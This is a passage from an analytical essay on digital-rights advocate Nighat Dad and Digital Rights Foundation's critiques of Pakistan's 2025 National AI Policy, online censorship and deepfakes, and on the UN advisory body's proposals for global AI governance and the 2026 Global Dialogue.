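But even that video isn't evidence that AI changed the result. Showing that would require an estimate of how many people voted differently because of a fake, compared with the margin of victory. Dad's article offers no such estimate for Pakistan or anywhere else, and she acknowledged that it wasn't yet clear how election observers would measure the effect. The Nation cites research by the Bangladeshi academic Sayeed Al-Zaman indicating that over 60% of people exposed to online disinformation are susceptible to believing it. But people who believe a false story don't necessarily change their vote, and the figure isn't specific to AI. AI could plausibly swing a close election, but these examples give no reason to think that it decided Pakistan's.

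There is better evidence for Dad's other worry, that voters will stop trusting real information. The Economist affair left readers unsure who had written an article in the magazine. A journalist in Peshawar told DRF's researchers about people who refused to believe real material because they assumed AI had made it.

As allegations of vote tampering spread on X after the vote of 8 February, the government took the cruder step of blocking the site. The ban was still in place when AFP interviewed Dad that autumn. She called blocking "a quick solution for the government" that violated free expression and access to information. In 2016 she had pointed out that the PTA couldn't delete individual tweets, which was why it had once banned YouTube entirely. Even if some of the allegations on X were false, the ban also cut off people reporting accurately on the count.

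AI may eventually make such censorship more precise. In Dawn's *Online freedoms* (2023), Dad cited that year's *Freedom on the Net*, an annual survey of internet freedom. It found that at least 22 countries had made platforms use machine learning to remove political, social or religious speech. This had not replaced website blocking, which a record 41 countries still used. Dad called for stronger data protection and independent watchdogs that did not simply follow the Global North's agenda.

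### The National AI Policy

Pakistan's cabinet approved a National AI Policy in late July 2025. The policy aims to train a million AI professionals by 2030, set up new funds and research centres, and create a national store of data for training AI. Digital Rights Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025) calls the policy an important step but argues that it contains few enforceable protections.

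One problem with Pakistan's AI policy is that it doesn't sort systems by risk. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts stricter duties on high-risk systems than on lower-risk ones. Pakistan's policy mentions human oversight of "high-risk" uses but doesn't define them. DRF acknowledges that the policy proposes audits, penalties and a public register of government AI systems. But without a law, a ministry that ignored these measures would face no consequences.

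A more basic problem is that Pakistan has no data protection law. The policy would pool large amounts of personal data before parliament has decided who may use it. It also creates an AI Directorate within a data protection commission that doesn't exist, because parliament hasn't passed the bill to establish it. The AI Council, which is meant to oversee the whole policy, also has no statutory basis and no enforcement power.

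The directorate would also issue guidelines on disinformation and "fake news", neither of which the policy defines. In Dawn's *Governing AI* (2025), Khilji points out that this overlaps with the new social media regulator's job, and that the policy never mentions PECA. He and DRF object that the government left civil society out of the main consultation. DRF had published comments on a 2023 draft, so officials had access to its views, but the final policy doesn't show whom they consulted or what they did with the replies.

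DRF wants a national AI law modelled on the EU's. The law would require audits by outside experts and give people harmed by an AI system a right to an explanation, an appeal and redress. It would also require developers of significant systems to assess the effects of those systems in advance, and it would ban some uses, such as profiling people by their faces without consent.

This appears to conflict with Dad's remark at a January 2026 meeting that Pakistan cannot "copy-paste Global North regulations", reported in The News' *Pakistan's AI policy lacks enforceable safeguards to protect rights* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Pakistan borrows the tiers but decides for itself what belongs in each. DRF has not drafted a list of what each tier would contain.

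Shmyla Khan reports that police in Karachi announced their first arrest using facial recognition in October 2025. Police in Punjab have a face-matching system that draws on more than 18 million records, including driving licences, and police in Lahore use software to predict crime. None of these projects has a publicly available risk assessment. The best defence of the national AI policy is that it is a plan, which governments often write before they legislate, and that strict rules could hold back an industry that barely exists. That might be a good reason to go easy on start-ups, but it doesn't apply to the police.

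Since then, the government has concentrated on investment. In October 2026 a minister told the Senate that an AI development programme was among the government's most significant plans, according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026). Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026) put the proposed first-year spending at 185 million rupees, less than 0.1% of the 283 billion total. The AI Council still did not exist in September 2026, according to a European Times report summarised by the Indian news agency IANS in *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026). A separate bill to regulate AI, introduced in the Senate in September 2024, was still a draft when DRF's study appeared.

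### What DRF's study found

For that study, DRF held 11 focus groups with 79 people across Pakistan between May and August 2025, and interviewed four experts. Sixty of the 79 also answered a survey:

- 65% worried about losing their privacy.
- 63% worried about disinformation.
- 50% worried about censorship using AI.
- 85% agreed that AI was a great tool for journalists.

The percentages are weak evidence about Pakistan as a whole. By the study's regional count, the participants were 43 journalists and 36 students, who probably use AI more than most people. The survey was voluntary, and the 65% amounts to 39 people. The records also contain an error. The regional figures add up to 31 women and 48 men, but a separate table gives 26 and 38, which leaves out 15 people.

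The discussions are more useful than the survey because participants explained their reasons. A woman in Balochistan said AI let her run a news channel alone when she couldn't afford to pay staff fairly. A reporter from Gilgit-Baltistan found it of little use for research because little data about the region exists. These views are informative even without a random sample, but they may not be typical.

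### Asking a censor for binding rules

Dad and DRF want binding rules on AI, but these would have to come from a state that they accuse of using vague laws to silence people. In the focus groups, a student from Gilgit-Baltistan said that regulating technology was ideally the state's job, but not in Pakistan, because those in power misuse the law. Other participants preferred codes of conduct. Shmyla Khan replies that without enforceable safeguards, companies and officials can do as they like. Dad made much the same objection to leaving safety to a platform's owner.

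Much of the difficulty disappears when the rules are separated by who has to obey them. Section 26A gives the police power over people who speak, whereas a duty to audit a facial recognition system constrains the police and gives them no new reason to arrest a journalist. Most of DRF's demands are of the second kind, including a human rights impact assessment (a study of whose rights a system may harm and how to prevent that) before any government body uses AI in ways that could seriously affect people. A government might ignore such a law, but it would struggle to censor anyone with it. Data protection needs more care, because without an exemption for journalism officials could use it to keep their own affairs private.

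Rules about content are much riskier, and here DRF doesn't always meet its own standard. It asks for "special legal measures" to stop people using generative AI against "the privacy, dignity, and inviolability of man". That wording is about as vague as the wording Dad objected to in 2016, and PECA's section 20 is already titled "Offences against dignity of a natural person". Shmyla Khan also suggests adding protection against AI-driven abuse to PECA while repealing its restrictions on legitimate speech, but Parliament could easily add the protection and keep the restrictions.

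Narrow definitions would help. Section 21 is hard to use against a reporter because it requires sexual material and intent to harm, but those requirements also exclude a fake hug that could put a woman in danger. A better offence might cover realistic fakes of an identifiable person, made without consent and spread to harass them, with an exemption for satire and reporting. Dad complained in 2016 that PECA didn't distinguish public figures from private people. But exempting all fakes of public figures would be a mistake, since it would leave Bokhari and Majeed unprotected.

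Even a well-worded law mainly helps a defendant in court. The NCCIA arrested Maitla before telling the public what the charges were, and an arrest can silence a journalist even without a conviction. Requiring a judge's approval before an arrest for speech would do more to prevent this than a better legal definition.

Independent oversight is harder to get than DRF's proposals suggest. The 2025 amendments already reserve a seat for a journalist on the regulator and another on each appeal tribunal, but the government fills those seats. DRF wants an AI Council that is independent of the state, and its later study adds "people's councils" with binding powers over high-risk systems. Neither proposal explains who would choose or pay the members, and their independence would depend largely on that. The courts might not provide a remedy either. Dad hesitated to challenge PECA in 2016 partly because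 she feared a judge might agree that the state should police morals online.

It would therefore be safer for parliament to start with laws that restrain the state, such as data protection and limits on police use of AI, and to create new offences only after narrowing section 26A and the blocking power. DRF's call for a moratorium on live facial recognition and predictive policing is consistent with this order. The government has shown little interest in this approach so far. The first public draft of the data protection law is more than five years old, while the 2025 amendments went from committee report to signature in six days.

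## Who takes part in global AI governance, and what the UN advisory body proposed

Pakistan can write its own rules for AI, but it has little influence over the foreign companies that build the most advanced systems. Dad also wants people from the global majority to take part in international decisions about AI. In October 2023 she joined a UN body asked to propose how countries should make those decisions.

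### Dad's argument for inclusion

Pieced together from several statements, the argument runs like this:

1. Companies build AI systems elsewhere and think about the global majority last.
2. The harms differ from place to place.
3. The people who live with a harm understand it best.
4. Rules copied from the global North will therefore miss some of the harm.

The first step extends Dad's complaint that platforms neglect users outside the West, which she made about content moderation, not AI. The second comes from her remarks on joining the UN body. According to Pakistan Press Foundation's *Pakistan's Nighat Dad joins UN chief Antonio Guterres' high-level AI advisory board*, she said members like her would bring the "realities of our own region and countries", so the conversation would not be "dominated by only the Global North or white people".

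The last two steps come from a roundtable that DRF held in January 2026 for more than 40 people, including officials from the telecoms regulator and the cybercrime agency. The News reported that Dad used her speech there to call for "governance built from the margins", centred on journalists facing censorship, women targeted by deepfakes and workers displaced by automation. She gave her warning against copying Northern regulations in the same speech.

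The second step is well supported. A fake video of a hug would be trivial in much of the world, but it could endanger a woman politician in Balochistan. Language matters too. A brief from the UN's new scientific panel on AI, described in a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A company that tests its models only in English won't notice these problems.

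The third step is partly right, because a woman whose face someone has put on a sexual video knows how it harmed her and which office turned her away. But she may not know whether software could have detected the video or which change to the law would have helped. The fourth step also needs limits, since a duty to let outsiders audit a system could work as well in Lahore as in Brussels, and DRF itself borrows from the EU's law. The argument is a stronger case for letting people decide locally which harms matter than for having different rules in every country.

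### How the advisory body worked

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its members came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They worked in government, business, universities and civil society, but served in a personal capacity. The body wrote an interim report in under two months, then met in Geneva and Singapore. More than 500 experts joined its 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects, and over 150 organisations sent written comments.

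*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, represents "a majority consensus". No member had to endorse every point, so it would be wrong to credit Dad with any one recommendation. When she joined, Dad said she intended to bring a human rights perspective. The body found the strongest support for one of its five principles, that AI governance should be grounded in international law, including human rights law. But that support came from governments, companies and academics as well as campaigners, so it is weak evidence of Dad's own influence.

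### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN to find out who was already making decisions. They included the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

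| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |

The "seven countries" half of this finding is less striking than it sounds, because the sample includes a G7 statement and only the G7's seven member countries could have joined everything. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it too depends on the sample, from which the body left out regional agreements and UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Signing a declaration also doesn't mean a country influenced it. Even so, a different sample probably wouldn't reverse such a lopsided regional pattern.

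### What the body recommended

The body made seven recommendations. The last column of the table gives their progress by late 2026.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report each year on AI's capabilities, risks and unknowns | At work since February 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and share serious incidents | First met in July 2026, and will meet once a year |
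| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for testing AI, and find gaps | General encouragement from a 2024 UN agreement |
| Capacity network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| Global fund | Help pay for computing, data and testing tools where countries lack them | Still a proposal |
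| Data framework | Set common principles for the origin and use of training data | General encouragement from the same agreement |
| Small AI office in the UN | Support the other six | The UN has an office for digital and emerging technologies, with a wider remit |

The fund is the most important proposal that hasn't been carried out. When the advisory body wrote, none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country. The body had in mind a "relatively modest" fund that could support small and medium-sized models, for example to train farmers in their own language, but it didn't promise to close the gap in computing power. In July 2026 Guterres told governments he would "shortly" submit recommendations for the fund, and in November it was still only a proposal.

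The body also considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. Its consultations had persuaded members that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some people it consulted disagreed and wanted an agency with "muscle and teeth".

The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for guarantees that countries won't turn it into weapons. The advisory body thought the comparison had limits because nuclear energy needs particular materials and governments control much of the equipment, whereas AI has countless uses and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The body also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build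 or difficult to hide.

The UN advisory body named some developments that could change its mind about an agency, including the prospect of AI that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, which is an argument for building an agency before it seems necessary. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that by June 2026 the UN's scientific panel was warning of catastrophic harm, either from misuse of AI or from the technology itself. The case for an agency is stronger now than it was in 2024, although governments may be no more willing to pay for one.

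### From New York to Geneva and Bridgetown

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its report on 19 September 2024. Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, which approved the panel and the dialogue in principle. The Compact also mentions the body's proposal for a fund, according to the body's slides, so negotiators must have known about the recommendations before they were published.

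The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out the details on 26 August 2025. The resolution gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and neither the panel nor the Dialogue may address military AI. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, and the UN must support it from existing resources.

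The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, but agreement had broken down by the time it appointed the panel on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States asked for a vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. However, many of the leading AI companies are American, and no other government has as much power over them.

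The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the meeting that every country had a seat at the table for the first time, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that, according to the co-chairs' summary, the more than 3,000 participants included delegations from 163 countries. The UN has 193 members, so not every country attended.

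Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because the General Assembly had unanimously adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024. He may have meant discussions outside the UN. If so, his figure is consistent with the advisory body's 118, and the Dialogue reached most of the countries that earlier initiatives had left out.

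On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. But he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press them to do it.

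### Does a seat bring any power?

Taking part in the Dialogue in Geneva gives a delegation little influence if the meeting can't decide anything. The organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported, and its co-chair Rein Tammsaar said its core achievement was creating a platform, according to a report from the Global Network Initiative. Speaking time was also limited, since five minutes for each of the 163 delegations would have taken more than 13 hours. The Dialogue has less power than Meta's Oversight Board, which can order the company to take down a post.

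Talks can still lead to firmer outcomes. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue in New York must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, suggested a more direct source of power at the Bridgetown summit. She wants governments to be able to cut off a company's AI models in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". A company could stop selling in Barbados without losing much money, but leaving would be much harder if dozens of countries set the same condition. They could plausibly agree on one in a forum like the Dialogue.

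The South Centre told the meeting, in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), that commitments needed financing and measurable progress. Guterres said there that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. Without the fund, many of the new participants will return to meetings in Geneva or New York with no more means to test or build AI than before.

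### Who fills the seats

The UN resolution allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation, which stops one country or university from dominating. But it doesn't require anyone to live or work in the global South, and nationality alone doesn't determine whose experience a member brings. In principle, 40 members of different nationalities could all work at 20 institutions in North America and Europe and still satisfy the rule.

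They could still be useful representatives. A Nigerian scientist in California may still speak Hausa, know how people at home use their phones, and have access to computing power that few Nigerian universities could offer. But she probably depends on a Northern employer for her salary, and she doesn't have to live with the results of a bad rule in Kano. The UN should publish where each panel member works and who funds them, as well as their nationality.

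Dad's own career blurs the line. Victims in Pakistan contact her helpline directly, so the objection applies to her less than to most. Yet she also sits on a board that Meta funds, and *Nighat Dad*, her speaker page for the HumanX technology conference, describes her as an adviser to the French government on digital governance.

A more serious problem for Dad's argument is that seats at the UN go mainly to governments. More seats for the global majority would mean a seat for the Pakistani state, which arrests journalists under the law that Dad has opposed since 2016. Officials who want power to remove "fake news" could use Dad's own language about realities and regions to present it as a local answer to a local harm, and say that foreigners who object are imposing Northern values.

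The UN process only partly guards against this. The resolution lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects, and campaigners can attend the open sessions. But the consultations to agree on common understandings in 2027 will be between governments, with other contributions only taken into account. The panel is vulnerable too. Ukraine abstained in the vote on its members because it had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

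Excluding these governments wouldn't protect their citizens, who would face the same censorship and lose one place to complain about it. It would be better to give people outside government a formal role in the negotiations and pay for them to attend. The resolution currently only encourages donors to cover travel costs. Some groups are organised enough to use a formal role. In July 2026, two coalitions called for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*. They are also closer than most foreign ministries to what Dad means by the margins.

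### Whether fear of AI is a luxury

Payal Arora, an anthropologist who studies how people in the Global South use technology, argues that fear of AI is a luxury of the Global North. In her view, people with few other opportunities are more likely to see AI as a chance to get ahead, and campaigners who speak mainly of harm don't represent them.

DRF's own survey gives Arora some support, since most respondents were enthusiastic about AI as a tool for journalists. But most also worried about their privacy, so enthusiasm and worry evidently go together. The Bridgetown summit also counts against the idea that only the North is in a position to worry about AI, since a small Caribbean state co-hosted it and participants urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced AI models under human control.

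Dad's remarks on joining the UN body and at the 2026 roundtable concern human rights, censorship, deepfakes and lost jobs, and don't mention AI that escapes human control. The programme for HumanX, held in San Francisco in April 2026, listed her for a session on the "AI race" and a roundtable called "Whose Safety? Whose AI?". The organisers' description of the roundtable covers gendered harm and what AI safety means outside "traditional policy frameworks". It doesn't record what Dad said, so it doesn't show that she dismisses the larger risks.

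Dad's argument for inclusion would need some changes to cover risks such as a loss of control over advanced AI. Nobody has lived through one, so nobody can claim to know it best from experience, and the danger might be much the same in Lahore as in London. The argument could still rest on the simpler point that people who would bear the consequences should have a say in how much risk companies take. Local knowledge would still matter for preparation, because the help a country needs depends on how strong its cyber defences are and whether it has someone to call at an AI company whose system has broken into a bank.
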